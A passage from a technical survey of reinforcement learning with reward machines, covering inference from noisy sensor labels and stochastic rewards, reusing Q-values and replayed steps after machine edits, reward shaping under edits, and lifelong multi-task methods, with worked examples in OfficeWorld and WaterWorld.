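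In an example with ten episodes, the agent's belief usually assigns a probability of 0.9 to the actual outcome. If the probability is 0.02 in one episode, the average negative log probability (using natural logs) is 0.49 and the agent keeps its machine. If it is 0.02 in two episodes, the average is 0.87 and the agent relearns the machine. The agent therefore tolerates occasional sensor errors but replaces a machine that fails regularly.

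Two further rules make the choice of β less critical:

- **Warm-up period.** After relearning, the agent must complete a minimum number of episodes before it may relearn again.
- **Score gate.** The agent adopts a new machine only if it scores strictly better than the old one on the stored examples.

An average over all episodes since the last relearning also reacts slowly after a long run of ordinary episodes. With the same numbers, an agent that has had 1,000 ordinary episodes relearns only after 150 surprising ones in a row.

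The first version of the method, in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), used tables of Q-values and had no score gate. Its agents relearned more often as noise increased. Each time, an agent discarded its policy along with the machine, and its performance dropped suddenly. On the noisiest coffee-and-mail task, many agents relearned near the end of training and had no time to recover. (The 2024 paper also prints the test backwards, with relearning when the average falls below β.) In the 2026 experiments, relearning was about equally frequent at all noise levels, which Parać and colleagues attribute to agents now collecting more traces between checks.

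### Fitting a machine to doubtful traces

When the agent relearns, it has to avoid fitting the errors in its stored traces. It first turns each noisy trace into ten definite ones by randomly including each event according to its estimated probability. A coffee event with probability 0.65 typically appears in about six or seven of the ten. The agent then deletes empty labels and merges repeated ones. It also uses the beginnings of completed traces as examples of incomplete traces.

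ISA would require the new machine to fit every example. Prob-IRM instead gives each example a finite penalty and looks for the machine with the lowest score:

score = length of the machine's rules + penalties of the examples it gets wrong

The penalty for ignoring an example is high if it appears in many samples and low if it appears only once, perhaps because of a false alarm. The agent also weights the classes of goal, dead-end and incomplete traces to keep a common class from outweighing a rare one. This matters early in training, when an agent that moves at random breaks many decorations and seldom delivers coffee.

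ISA tries small machines first and stops at the first size that fits. This strategy fails when the penalty for not fitting an example is finite, because a tiny machine that fits few of the examples already counts as a solution. Prob-IRM therefore searches all machines with up to ten states at once.

### Keeping rare branches alive

Finite penalties let a learner ignore rare examples, which can become a problem as the policy improves. The agent then follows a few good routes, and its new traces become alike. Suppose the task is to collect coffee and mail in either order, and the agent has learned to fetch the coffee first. Traces that begin with mail become rare, and the learner may drop that branch from the machine. Methods for exact labels don't have this problem, because they must satisfy every stored trace, however rare.

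Prob-IRM counters this by generating examples from the machine it already has:

1. It lists every path from the initial state to the accepting and rejecting states.
2. From each path, it forms all subsequences of the conditions on the edges.
3. It turns each subsequence into a trace, using the smallest label that satisfies each condition, and runs the machine on it to see whether the trace is a goal, dead-end or incomplete trace.

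For the task of visiting A, B, C and D in order, one path covers a map where A and B share a cell. Its three conditions, "A and B", "C but not D" and "D", form seven subsequences. The subsequence with only the first two conditions gives the trace {A, B}, {C}, which the machine classifies as incomplete.

These generated examples counted a quarter as much as sampled ones in the experiments. Agents that used them learned the hardest ball-touching task substantially faster at the highest noise level. But if the old machine contains a mistake, the agent also generates examples of the mistake and has to outweigh them with new traces, a drawback that Parac and colleagues do not measure.

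### Results at three noise levels

The tests took place in OfficeWorld and in WaterWorld, the domain of moving coloured balls. OfficeWorld had three tasks, each run on five sets of ten random maps. WaterWorld had twelve balls in six colours, three tasks and five random starting arrangements. Each Prob-IRM agent competed with three others:

- An agent with a correct handcrafted machine, which also kept a belief over machine states.
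- ISA, which treated the sensor output as exact.
- Recurrent PPO, which had no machine and relied on a neural network with memory.

The noise levels were sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. A confidence of 0.8 means that 80 percent of detections are correct. This noise is milder than it may sound, because a coffee sensor on a grid with two coffee cells must be right on about 99.5 percent of all steps to reach that confidence. In the main tests, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in the task that needs both coffee and mail, where both sensors were noisy.

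| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to office | Matches the handcrafted machine at all levels | Good at 1.0, much worse with noise | Never solves it consistently |
| Coffee and mail to office | Matches it at all levels | Good at 1.0, worse still with noise | Fails |
| Visit A, B, C, D | Solves it at 1.0 and 0.9, weaker at 0.8 | Good at 1.0, does not converge with noise | Fails |
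| Touch red, green, blue | Close to the handcrafted machine at all levels | Good at 1.0, much worse with noise | Much slower |
| Red before green, blue at any time | Matches it, and as quickly | Worse with noise | Slower, but solves it |
| Touch red, green, blue, cyan | Solves it at all levels | Fails even at 1.0 | No progress |

On the coffee task, Prob-IRM took longer than the agent with a handcrafted machine because it had to find its machine first. Its weaker result for A to D at 0.8 came from one difficult set of maps. ISA's failure on the last task is weak evidence about the effect of noise, because the agents trained in large batches. ISA received all the conflicting examples in a batch at once, and its solver ran out of time. The original version of ISA, which relearns after each counterexample, had done better.

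Parac and colleagues varied how many places an agent had to visit in order, with a sensor confidence of 0.8. Agents did well with up to three places, worse with four and far worse with five. The researchers' explanation is that the chance of an error-free goal trace shrinks exponentially as tasks get longer. If sampling keeps each required event with probability 0.8, a sampled trace contains all the required events 51 percent of the time for three places but only 33 percent of the time for five. False alarms make an error-free trace even less likely.

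### Which parts of the method matter

Parac and colleagues also switched off or varied individual parts of their method. On the coffee task, shaping sped up learning and slightly raised the final return. Balancing the three classes of traces made learning faster and steadier. Without balancing, the first machines encoded only that decorations are bad.

The relearning threshold, β, made little difference on the coffee-and-mail task. Agents performed about equally well with values from 0, where they relearned at every opportunity, to 2, where they waited until their average error was equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of 13.5 percent. This is because the score gate blocks new machines that do not fit the examples better. The total penalty across all examples mattered more. At 100 or 200 points, the learner tended to select machines too simple to solve the task reliably. Larger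 totals gave better but more variable results, and the default was 3,200.

A simpler alternative to the belief is to treat every event above a fixed probability as certain. At a confidence of 0.8, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well on the coffee task, but a cut-off of 0.9 rejected every detection and made learning impossible. This sensor model gives every detection of an event the same probability, so a cut-off accepts all of them or none.

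When the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the agent with the handcrafted machine. The handcrafted machine has a direct edge from u₀ to the accepting state, and false detections gradually shift belief along it. The agent ends the episode once its combined belief in the accepting and rejecting states reaches 0.5. Belief reached the accepting state more slowly in the learned machines, so fewer episodes ended too early. A machine that is correct for exact labels is not always the best for noisy labels.

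Searching for machines took little time on easy tasks and a great deal on some hard ones. The table gives its average share of total run time, in percent:

| Task | Confidence 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Highest single run at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to office | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Coffee and mail to office | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Visit A, B, C, D | 0.18 | 1.75 | 27.14 | 75.42 |
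| Red, green, blue | 0.05 | 0.23 | 2.40 | 7.10 |
| Red before green, blue at any time | 1.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 2.23 |
| Red, green, blue, cyan | 3.90 | 2.99 | 5.83 | 30.66 |

Examples accumulate during training, so each search is harder than the last. In the 2024 version, with all sensors noisy, it became hard to train reliably on the coffee task once fewer than about 75 percent of detections were correct. At 50 percent, the runs did not finish within 24 hours.

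### Belief that rises while the agent stands still

The belief update treats every step as new, independent evidence. Suppose the agent has stepped onto (3, 6), where the sensor reports coffee, and then walks into the wall twice. It stays in the same cell and receives the same reading each time:

| Event | Belief in "no coffee" | Belief in "has coffee" |
|---|---|---|
| Steps onto (3, 6) | 0.35 | 0.65 |
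| Hits the wall once | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Hits the wall again | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Each step multiplies the belief in "no coffee" by about 0.35, as if the agent had another chance to find coffee. But the cell either has a coffee machine or it doesn't, and repeating the same reading adds no information. The effect also occurs without any detection. At 0.0002 per step, 500 such steps raise the belief in "has coffee" to almost 10 percent.

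Prob-IRM takes this update from *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), which also describes the problem and proposes a recurrent neural network that learns how readings depend on one another. That network needs the true labels during training. Parac and colleagues keep the update unchanged and report that the flaw had little practical effect in their experiments.

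### Restarting when the labels change

Verginis and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating what is in each cell. The agent stores a probability for every proposition in every cell and updates it by Bayes' rule after each reading. With the 99 percent sensor, one detection raises the probability of coffee in a cell to 0.65. A second reading with an independent error raises it to 0.995 if the sensor detects coffee again and lowers it to 0.02 if it doesn't.

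The agent then treats every proposition with a probability of at least 0.5 as true and runs JIRP on the resulting labels, so one counterexample still triggers relearning. A large enough change in the label estimates also triggers it. The agent keeps one set of estimates for training and another that it updates at every step. After each episode, it compares the two using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. If the divergence reaches a threshold, the agent adopts the newer estimates and discards its machine, its Q-values and all its counterexamples. Discarding the counterexamples makes sense because their labels came from the old estimates.

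This method converges to an optimal policy if the estimated labels eventually become correct for every cell and the episodes are as long as JIRP's proof requires. Until then, there may be no machine that fits the traces, so Verginis and colleagues limited the agent to four machine states and 20 stored traces in their experiments on house floor plans. The agent had to visit a bedroom or an office and then the kitchen. It learned this in a similar number of steps with several sensor models, including some with random error rates. Without updates to the label estimates, inference took so long on 12 of the 75 floor plans that the researchers left those plans out.

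Estimates for individual cells are hard to maintain in a continuous environment, where the agent rarely returns to exactly the same state. They also require each cell to keep the same label, so they cannot be used if the layout changes between episodes.

### Endless alternation between two machines

Prob-IRM's finite penalties can make an agent switch between two machines forever, even with perfect sensors. Parac and colleagues construct an example in which the agent alternates between going left to A and right to B, either of which completes the task. An edge in the machine carries a penalty of 6 points, and the penalties of all examples add up to 10.

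After the first visit to A, the A example has the full penalty of 10. Adding an edge for 6 points is cheaper than ignoring it, so the agent learns a machine that accepts only A. After the first visit to B, each example has a penalty of 5. The three possible machines now score as follows:

- Accept only A: 6 for the edge and 5 for ignoring B, or 11 in total.
- Accept only B: also 11.
- Accept both: 12 for two edges.

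The correct machine is the worst of the three, and the agent keeps the one it has. Each further visit to B contradicts this machine and increases B's share of the penalties. After the second such visit, the rounded penalties are 3 for A and 7 for B. Accepting only B now costs 9 points, accepting both costs 12 and accepting only A costs 13, so the agent switches to B. Visits to A then become the counterexamples, and the process repeats:

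| Relearning | Machine accepts | Traces counted for A | Traces counted for B | Penalty of A | Penalty of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 10 | none |
| 2 | B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | A | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | A | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | B | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

The score gate does not stop the cycle, because each new machine does score better than the old one at the moment of the switch. The cycle arises because the penalty for ignoring a previously covered example can become low enough that the learner ignores it again. Infinite penalties would prevent this. Once the agent had visited both A and B, every later machine would have to accept both. Prob-IRM would then behave like ISA, which provably reaches a correct machine after finitely many steps, but Prob-IRM would also have to fit every sensor error.

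Parac and colleagues expect such cycles to be rare in practice, for two reasons. First, the ignored example must make up about 55 percent of the counted traces before its penalty rounds up to 6, and reaching that share takes more traces as the totals grow. The tenth relearning takes 7 new counterexamples, and the hundredth takes about 500 million. Second, a trained agent tends to repeat a narrow set of routes, so the proportions of its examples stop changing.

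The numbers in the example are also unusual. In the tests of different penalty budgets, each edge carried a penalty of 2 points and the default budget was 3,200. At those settings, ignoring half of the successful traces would add a penalty of hundreds of points, so the agent would add the second edge instead. Lowering the budget to get simpler machines makes a cycle more likely.

### When the rewards themselves are noisy

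Rewards can vary even when labels are exact. In the Mining task of *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, an agent collects equipment, digs up gold or platinum and sells it at a price that depends on the ore's purity and the state of the market. Two trips with identical labels might earn rewards of 0.95 and 1, which makes their traces prefix-inconsistent.

Jan Corazza, Ivan Gavran and Daniel Neider first published this work in 2022, and the longer 2025 version describes the same method. In a stochastic reward machine, transitions between states remain deterministic, but each outputs a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. Two machines with the same average rewards have the same optimal policies, so an agent needs only the averages. *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues,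 2021) places the randomness in the transitions instead, which suits rewards that take only a few distinct values.

The simplest way to infer a stochastic machine is to average out the noise. When a trace contradicts the candidate machine, the agent repeats the same trajectory until it has enough samples, averages the rewards and gives the averages to JIRP. This method, the paper's baseline, is slow, and the agent may be unable to repeat a trajectory in an environment with random outcomes.

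The main algorithm, stochastic reward machine inference (SRMI), needs no repetitions. The agent must know a limit ε on how far a reward can lie from the middle of its range. A trace counts as a counterexample only if some reward differs from the machine's average output by more than ε. Suppose ε = 0.1 and a one-state candidate pays an average of 1 for every office label. The agent responds to different rewards at the office like this:

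| Reward received | Response |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | Keep the machine, since the reward is within 0.1 of the prediction |
| 0.85 | Lower the output to 0.95, which is within 0.1 of both rewards so far |
| 0, on a walk without coffee | Infer a new machine, since no single output is within 0.1 of both 0 and 0.85 |

SRMI thus distinguishes surprises that require only new output values from those that require a new structure. To find a new structure, it uses the same kind of search as JIRP, with numerical constraints that keep each average output within ε of the stored rewards. It then sets each output to the midpoint between the highest and lowest rewards recorded for that transition. In the published algorithm, the agent resets its Q-values after either kind of repair, so even a small correction to an output interrupts policy learning.

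SRMI cannot cycle as Prob-IRM can because, as in JIRP, each new machine must be consistent with every stored counterexample. SRMI provably converges to a machine with the correct average rewards and to an optimal policy, provided that episodes are long enough and the noise does not hide real differences. As an example of noise hiding a difference, one delivery might give a reward anywhere from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5, and another a reward between 0.1 and 0.2, with an average of 0.15. With ε = 0.5, a single output could cover both, and the agent might never tell them apart.

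The experiments compared SRMI with the baseline and JIRP over ten runs each. In Mining, the baseline repeated each contradictory trajectory 20 times. SRMI reached an optimal policy sooner, while JIRP inferred larger and larger machines until it ran out of time. In Harvest, the second task, an agent plants, waters, harvests and sells a crop, and the average payment depends on the condition of the field at harvest. The condition changes at random, so the same trajectory seldom occurs twice. SRMI found an optimal policy, but the baseline got stuck trying to collect just five samples, and JIRP timed out again. Without noise, all three algorithms performed equally well on both tasks, so SRMI's tolerance for noise did not slow it down.

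The tolerance applies only to rewards. A missed coffee still produces a reward of 1 where the machine predicts 0, a difference far larger than the tolerance of ε = 0.1, so SRMI stores that trace permanently. It also stores a trace permanently when the reward rule changes by more than the noise can explain.

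## What the agent can keep when its machine is edited

When a reward machine changes, the agent usually has a partly trained policy, which many agents discard. The basic version of JIRP resets all Q-values after each inference, and Prob-IRM starts again with an untrained network. An agent could often keep part of what it has learned. How much it can keep depends on which part of the machine was edited and whether the agent stored its individual steps.

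Two edits of the coffee task show the difference. In the first, a designer inserts a mail stop, so the agent must fetch coffee, then mail, then go to the office. The new machine's working states are v₀ (nothing yet), v₁ (coffee but no mail) and v₂ (only the office left). In the second, the designer adds a visit to mark A after the office and moves the reward of 1 from the office to A. This machine's working states are w₀ (nothing yet), w₁ (carrying coffee) and w₂ (coffee delivered, A still to visit).

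### Equivalent machine states

Xu and colleagues call two machine states equivalent if machines started in them output the same rewards for every sequence of labels. The old state u₁, in which the agent carries coffee, is equivalent to v₂. From either state, reaching the office gives a reward of 1, reaching a decoration ends the episode with a reward of 0, and other labels change nothing. An agent in v₂ has also fetched the mail, but that no longer affects any reward.

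Xu and colleagues prove that equivalent states have equal optimal Q-functions, provided that the environment is the same. Their proof works by induction on the number of steps left:

1. With one step left, the value of an action is its expected immediate reward. Equivalent states output the same reward for every label, so these values agree.
2. After any label, the successors of equivalent states are again equivalent. If some sequence told the successors apart, the label followed by that sequence would tell the original states apart.
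3. If the values agree with k − 1 steps left, they therefore agree with k steps left.
4. As k grows, these values converge to the optimal Q-values, so those agree too.

### Finding a trace that separates two machines

There are infinitely many label sequences, but a breadth-first search over pairs of states can check equivalence in a few steps:

1. Start with the pair of states to compare.
2. For each label, compare the two rewards. If they differ, the labels leading to this point separate the two states.
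3. If they agree, add the pair of next states to the queue, unless it has been there before.
4. If the queue runs empty, the states are equivalent.

A terminal state is treated as a state that outputs 0 forever. From u₁ and v₂, the search reaches only that same pair and pairs of terminal states, and it finds no difference in reward. From u₀ and v₀, no single label produces different rewards, but coffee leads to u₁ and v₁, where the office yields 1 in the old machine and 0 in the new one. The search tries shorter sequences first, so "coffee, office" is a shortest sequence that separates the two machines. The lemmas of Xu and colleagues imply that, for machines with n₁ and n₂ states, a shortest separating sequence has at most n₁ + n₂ + 1 labels.

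The environment may not be able to produce that sequence. In OfficeWorld, no walk yields coffee and office on successive moves. To find a walk, the search can add the agent's cell to each pair and follow only moves the map allows. From the usual start, it finds left, right, down, down, with the labels coffee, empty, empty, office. The agent can take this walk to learn which of the two machines is right. If the agent does not know the map, it can search through the transitions it has recorded.

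The loop-cutting argument that Shehab and colleagues apply to histories also limits the length of this walk. A shortest separating walk has at most |S| · n₁ · n₂ steps, where |S| is the number of environment states and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of states in the two machines. This gives 432 steps for OfficeWorld with two two-state machines. The bound in JIRP's convergence proof is about 2 · 10³³ steps for the same case, because Xu and colleagues track sets of possible cells instead of single cells. Under the smaller bound, the 1,000-step episodes in JIRP's office experiments are long enough for a two-state target.

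Comparing states only on possible walks also makes more of them equivalent. The 2018 and 2020 coffee machines differ only when a decoration and an office share a cell, which never happens in the usual grid. Under the strict definition, the states for carrying coffee in the two machines are still not equivalent, so an agent that switched between the machines would discard all its values.

### Copying Q-functions between successive machines

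Each time the refined version of JIRP replaces its candidate machine, it compares every state of the new machine with every state of the old one. When two states are equivalent, it copies the old state's Q-function to the new state. The remaining new states start with fresh Q-functions. Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP still converges to an optimal policy with this change.

How much the copying helps is unknown. Xu and colleagues tested it only together with two other refinements, batches of counterexamples and the faster inference by state merging, and they compared the combination with other learning methods, not with JIRP without copying. Batching also gave the agent few chances to copy. In the office experiments, the agent could replace its machine only once every 30 episodes of 1,000 steps, and it reached the optimum within 150,000 steps, so it could have copied at most five times.

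The theorem concerns optimal Q-functions, but the agent copies its current estimates, which can be poor for two reasons. The first is that the agent may lack the relevant experience. After the mail edit, it needs good values for the route from the mail to the office. QRM provides them if the agent ever walked that route, since each step updates the Q-values for every machine state. Q-learning on the product provides them only if the agent walked the route while carrying coffee, which a well-trained coffee agent has little reason to do.

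The other reason is specific to JIRP. The agent updates its values for the current machine state using the rewards it receives, even when they contradict the candidate machine. The one-state candidate from the inference example gives a reward of 1 for every office label. When the agent arrives without coffee and receives 0, it lowers its value for stepping into the office. The next machine may have a state, reached after the agent gets coffee, that is equivalent to that single state. The agent then copies the lowered value into this new state, where the office does give a reward of 1, and has to relearn the correct value.

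### How far an edit reaches

Suppose the mail is four steps from the coffee machine and three from the office, and mark A is five steps from the office. With γ = 0.9, the best action has these values:

| Situation | Original task | Mail before the office | A after the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, nothing collected | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| At the coffee machine, coffee just collected | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
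| One step from the office, everything collected | 1 | 1 | 0.59 |

Inserting the mail stop doesn't change the last leg of the task, so the agent can reuse the whole Q-function of u₁ for v₂. With 108 cells and four actions, this Q-function supplies 432 of the new machine's 1,296 Q-values. The other two states need new ones. After the visit to A is added, the agent can't reuse any Q-function unchanged. In w₁ it still has to walk to the office, but it earns its reward five steps later than before. In w₂ it has to go to a place that wasn't a destination in the old task.

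For a given environment, the optimal Q-function of a machine state u depends only on the edges the machine can still reach from u. If no path from u leads to an edited edge, the machine behaves exactly as before from u onwards, and the agent can keep its Q-values for u. If a path does lead to one, the edit can change later rewards and therefore the discounted return from u, so the old Q-values may be wrong.

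Both examples fit this rule. The mail stop redirects the edge that leaves u₀ on coffee, and u₁ cannot return to u₀, so u₁ is unaffected. The visit to A redirects the edge that leaves u₁ on office, which both working states can reach, so both are affected. A program can find the affected states by starting at the state where the edited edge begins and following edges backwards. In the DoorKey machine, adding the missing penalty for losing the key affects the states before and after picking up the key, but not the state in which the door is already open. In a patrol machine that visits four places in a loop, every state can reach every edge, so any real edit affects all the states.

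The old policy for a state may still be useful even if the edit changes what comes after that state. In the task with mark A, there is one office, and the rest of the task takes the same five steps from there. Each value in w₁ is therefore the old value in u₁ times 0.59, and the best action in every cell is the same. Tabular Q-learning converges from any starting values, so the agent could copy the values from u₁ into w₁ even though the states are not equivalent. It would then head for the office immediately. But once training has lowered the value of stepping into the office from 1 to 0.59, the outdated value of stepping away from it, 0.81, is higher, so the agent tries that too before its policy settles. With two offices, the copied policy could be wrong, because the office nearer to the agent might be farther from A.

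Such edits affect the options of HRM less. An option for reaching the office does not depend on what comes afterwards, so its route remains valid when the designer adds a stop at the end. The agent only needs to retrain the high-level values it uses to choose among options.

### Replaying stored steps through the new machine

An agent that has kept its steps can also recompute their rewards. It takes each stored transition (s, a, s′) with its label, ignores the old reward, and runs the label through the new machine from every machine state, as CRM does with fresh steps. For the task that ends at mark A, two stored steps give these results:

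| Stored step | Label | From w₀ | From w₁ | From w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5) to (4, 4) | office | stays, reward 0 | to w₂, reward 0 | stays, reward 0 |
| onto the cell of mark A | A | stays, reward 0 | stays, reward 0 | accepting, reward 1 |

The agent can relearn from its buffer even after an edit that leaves no Q-function it can still use. OfficeWorld has 432 combinations of cell and action, and taking the same action in the same cell always leads to the same result. If the buffer contains each combination once, the agent can learn the optimal policy for the new machine without taking another step in the environment. With a learning rate of 1, nine passes through the buffer propagate the reward at A back to the start of the nine-step route.

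The method depends on three conditions:

- **The agent stored the labels.** Otherwise it needs the raw transitions and a labelling function that it can run on them again.
- **The vocabulary is the same.** If the new task includes a visit to the printer and no detector looked for printers before, every old label implies that there was none. The agent would learn from its buffer that the printer does not exist.
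- **The dynamics are unchanged.** A stored step through a doorway is misleading if someone has since closed the door.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a variant in which the agent replays whole traces. When the automaton changes, the agent sets its Q-values to 0, except at accepting automaton states. It then runs each stored trace through the new automaton from the beginning and trains on each step paired with its new automaton state. This is possible because the automaton is deterministic, so a trace determines its state at every step.

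Replaying traces yields one experience per step instead of one for each machine state, and the agent must have stored the steps in order. It also provides no experience of a leg added to the end of a task, such as going from the office to A after delivering the coffee. Episodes of the original coffee task stop on delivery, so no stored trace contains a later step. Replaying single steps from every machine state does cover the new leg, as long as the agent has at some point walked from the office to A without coffee.

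### Why Prob-IRM starts over

Parac and colleagues use neither route. Prob-IRM keeps its traces as examples for inferring the next machine, but it initialises a new policy after each relearning. Parts of the design make reuse difficult. Its learning algorithm, PPO, trains on episodes the current policy has just produced, so a buffer of old steps is of little use. Its network receives the belief as a list with one entry per machine state. A new machine may use the second entry for a different stage of the task, and the old weights would then respond to it wrongly.

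How much training the agent loses depends on how often the machine changes. On the coffee task, the agent found a reliable machine after relearning it once, so it lost only its earliest training. On the coffee-and-mail task, agents relearned the machine several times. The published pseudocode restarts the policy after every search for a machine, even if the old machine is then kept because of the score gate. But agents that searched at every opportunity performed about as well as the others, which would be hard to explain if each search had erased the policy. The code used in the experiments presumably restarted the policy only when the machine had changed.

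### Shaping after an edit

Editing the machine also changes the potentials Φ(u), on which the extra rewards for progress depend. Adding the mail stop raises the number of machine states from four to five. The table compares the two potentials described earlier. One is the distance formula |U| − d, where d is the length of the shortest route to the accepting state. The other is −v(u), from Toro Icarte and colleagues, where v(u) is the best return the agent could get if it could choose the labels. The values in the table hold if events occur one at a time, so that no edge skips a stage of the task.

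| Progress | \|U\| − d, before | \|U\| − d, after | −v(u), before | −v(u), after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 2 | −0.9 | −0.81 |
| Coffee but no mail | 3 | 3 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Coffee and mail | 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 |

Equivalent states always have equal potentials under −v(u), because v(u) depends only on future rewards, but the distance formula can give them different potentials, as it does for u₁ and v₂. This difference affects copied Q-values because, if terminal states have potential 0, shaping lowers every Q-value in a machine state by that state's potential. The agent must therefore subtract 1 from each value it copies from u₁ to v₂, whose potential is 1 higher. If it doesn't, its choices within v₂ stay the same, but in v₁ it overestimates the value of moving to v₂ until training corrects the error.

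An edit in the middle of an episode causes a further problem. Shaping is harmless because the potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels the one it pays on leaving. Suppose an agent has collected coffee and happens to cross the mail cell on its fifth step, and the designer inserts the mail stop at that moment. Running the episode's labels through the new machine puts the agent in v₂. It entered with a potential of 3 but leaves with a potential of 4. The difference remains in the discounted sum:

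0.9⁵ · (3 − 4) ≈ −0.59

An agent that has not yet fetched its coffee has a potential of 2 before and after the edit, so it loses nothing. The leftover depends on what the agent did, so shaping can now favour the wrong policy. One edit spoils a single episode, but an agent whose machine changes often could learn from many spoiled episodes.

The simple remedy is to edit only between episodes, when no cancellation is pending. JIRP and Prob-IRM both do this. A patrol task that never ends offers no such moment. For that case, the agent can use a result by Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, who let the potential depend on time:

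F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time it arrives in s′. In a reward machine, the machine state takes the place of s. In the example, the state's potential was 3 when the agent entered, so the formula still uses 3 when the agent leaves, whatever potential the new machine assigns to that state. All the potentials except the first one of the episode cancel again. To apply the formula, the agent only has to remember the potential its current state had when it arrived.

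Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated the result with potentials that changed at random and never settled. They also proved that choosing the Q-table's starting values can't reproduce the effect of changing potentials. With fixed potentials, an agent without shaping behaves the same as a shaped one if its table starts at Φ. Once the potentials change, the two agents can act differently, and resetting the table to the new potentials would erase what the agent has learned.

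Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the conditions for the guarantee. The potentials must stay within fixed bounds in a task that never ends, and in an episodic task the terminal potential must not depend on the last action. Setting the terminal potential to 0 ensures this. When an agent moves from one machine state to another, its potential changes but the rule that assigns it stays fixed, so the ordinary theory applies. Only revising the rule itself, for example by editing the machine, requires the time-dependent version. If the revision depends on the agent's own learning history, as it does when the agent infers the machine, Bahrpeyma cautions that the guarantee covers a larger process that includes this history, and does not automatically carry over to the original task.

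Stored rewards need separate care. If a buffer contains rewards with the shaping already added, an agent might update only the potential on arrival and leave the one on departure as it was. For a step on which nothing happens while the agent has coffee and mail, this gives

0.9 · 4 − 3 = 0.6

Wandering forever then appears to be worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6, while delivering on the next step is worth 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent would learn never to deliver. If it recomputes both potentials under the new machine, wandering is worth −4 and delivering is worth −3. Delivering is then better by 1, the same difference as without shaping.

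*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) shows that this question arises in practice. Its method improves the potential throughout training and relies on the theorem of Devlin and Kudenko. According to Bahrpeyma, it also recomputes the shaped rewards in its buffer, but the published description does not make clear whether it updates both potentials or only one. Even if it updates both, the method differs slightly from what the theorem describes. Each revision gives the agent a correct but different shaping problem, and how well a neural network copes with that series is an open question. An agent with a reward machine can at least avoid mismatched potentials by storing labels and unshaped steps, and computing the shaping from the current machine whenever it replays them.

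## Policies and machines built to handle new tasks

An agent that copies Q-functions or replays old steps starts adapting only after its machine changes. A designer who expects new tasks can prepare earlier, for example by training one policy on many machines. The methods below shorten or eliminate training on a new task, provided that someone announces the task and describes it.

### A machine that grows with each task

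In LSRM, a 2021 lifelong-learning method by Zheng and colleagues, the agent keeps a single reward machine for all its tasks. Each machine state is a formula for what the agent still has to do and has its own Q-function. This LSRM is unrelated to the algorithm of the same name for symbolic reward machines.

Standard temporal logic makes such formulas hard to take apart. In F (coffee ∧ F office), no separate part stands for the smaller task F coffee. Zheng and colleagues therefore add an operator, "then", and write (F coffee) then (F office), which a program can split in two. When a task arrives, the agent extends its machine in four steps:

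1. It adds the formula for the whole task as a new state, unless the machine already has it.
2. If the formula has the form "φ then ψ", it also adds φ, which may turn up later as a task of its own.
3. It rewrites the formula for every possible label, using the progression technique described earlier, and adds each new result.
4. It repeats these steps for every formula it has added.

For two deliveries in a row, this gives:

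| Task | States added | States reused |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | "coffee then office", "coffee", "office" | none |
| Mail, then office | "mail then office", "mail" | "office" |

Each episode starts in the state for the current task. Both deliveries lead to the same formula, "office", so the agent has already learned the last part of the second one. The agent never changes an existing edge, and its old Q-functions stay valid as long as the map doesn't change.

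The new states need starting values. If a formula combines two learned tasks, the agent composes their Q-values, and Zheng and colleagues compared four ways of doing so:

| Starting values | Worked best for |
|---|---|
| The average of both tasks' Q-values | "and" |
| In each cell, the Q-values of the task with the higher best value | "or" |
| The first task's Q-values | "then" |
| The second task's Q-values | none |

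For "coffee then office", the agent starts with the values for "coffee" and heads straight for the coffee machine. These values are too high, and training has to correct them. For example, from the cell next to the coffee machine, the step that picks up coffee has a value of 1 in the "coffee" task but only 0.73 in the four-step delivery with γ = 0.9.

The same task can often be written in several ways, and the agent picks the version with the fewest parts it hasn't yet learned. If it has learned to deliver coffee and to deliver mail, it treats the joint delivery as "(coffee then office) and (mail then office)" instead of "(coffee and mail) then office". This choice sped up learning in both test domains. Zheng and colleagues state the rule that makes such versions equivalent for all formulas, but it has exceptions. "Coffee, then never a decoration" and "mail, then never a decoration" together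 forbid decorations after the first pickup, while "(coffee and mail), then never a decoration" forbids them only after the second. The rule still holds for the deliveries, because an office visit that follows the later pickup also follows the earlier one.

In the main experiment, agents learned six OfficeWorld tasks, two at a time, with 30,000 steps for each pair. In the Minecraft-like grid, they learned ten crafting tasks with 400,000 steps for each pair. Over 20 runs, LSRM with the best compositions learned faster than QRM, with or without shaping, in every phase but the first, when LSRM's memory was still empty. Even with the worst compositions, LSRM beat plain QRM. Both environments were grid worlds, and the agents used tables of Q-values and still had to train on every new task.

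### Policies that take the machine as input

Later work tries to remove that training. A policy can perform a new task zero-shot, meaning without any training on it, if its input describes the task well enough.

A neural network usually receives the machine state's index as a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single 1. This works for one machine but not for several, because the same index can mean different things in different machines. In the original machine for the coffee task, the second state means "go to the office". In the version with a mail stop, the second state means "fetch the mail" and the third means "go to the office". A policy trained on the original machine would skip the mail and have no training for the third index.

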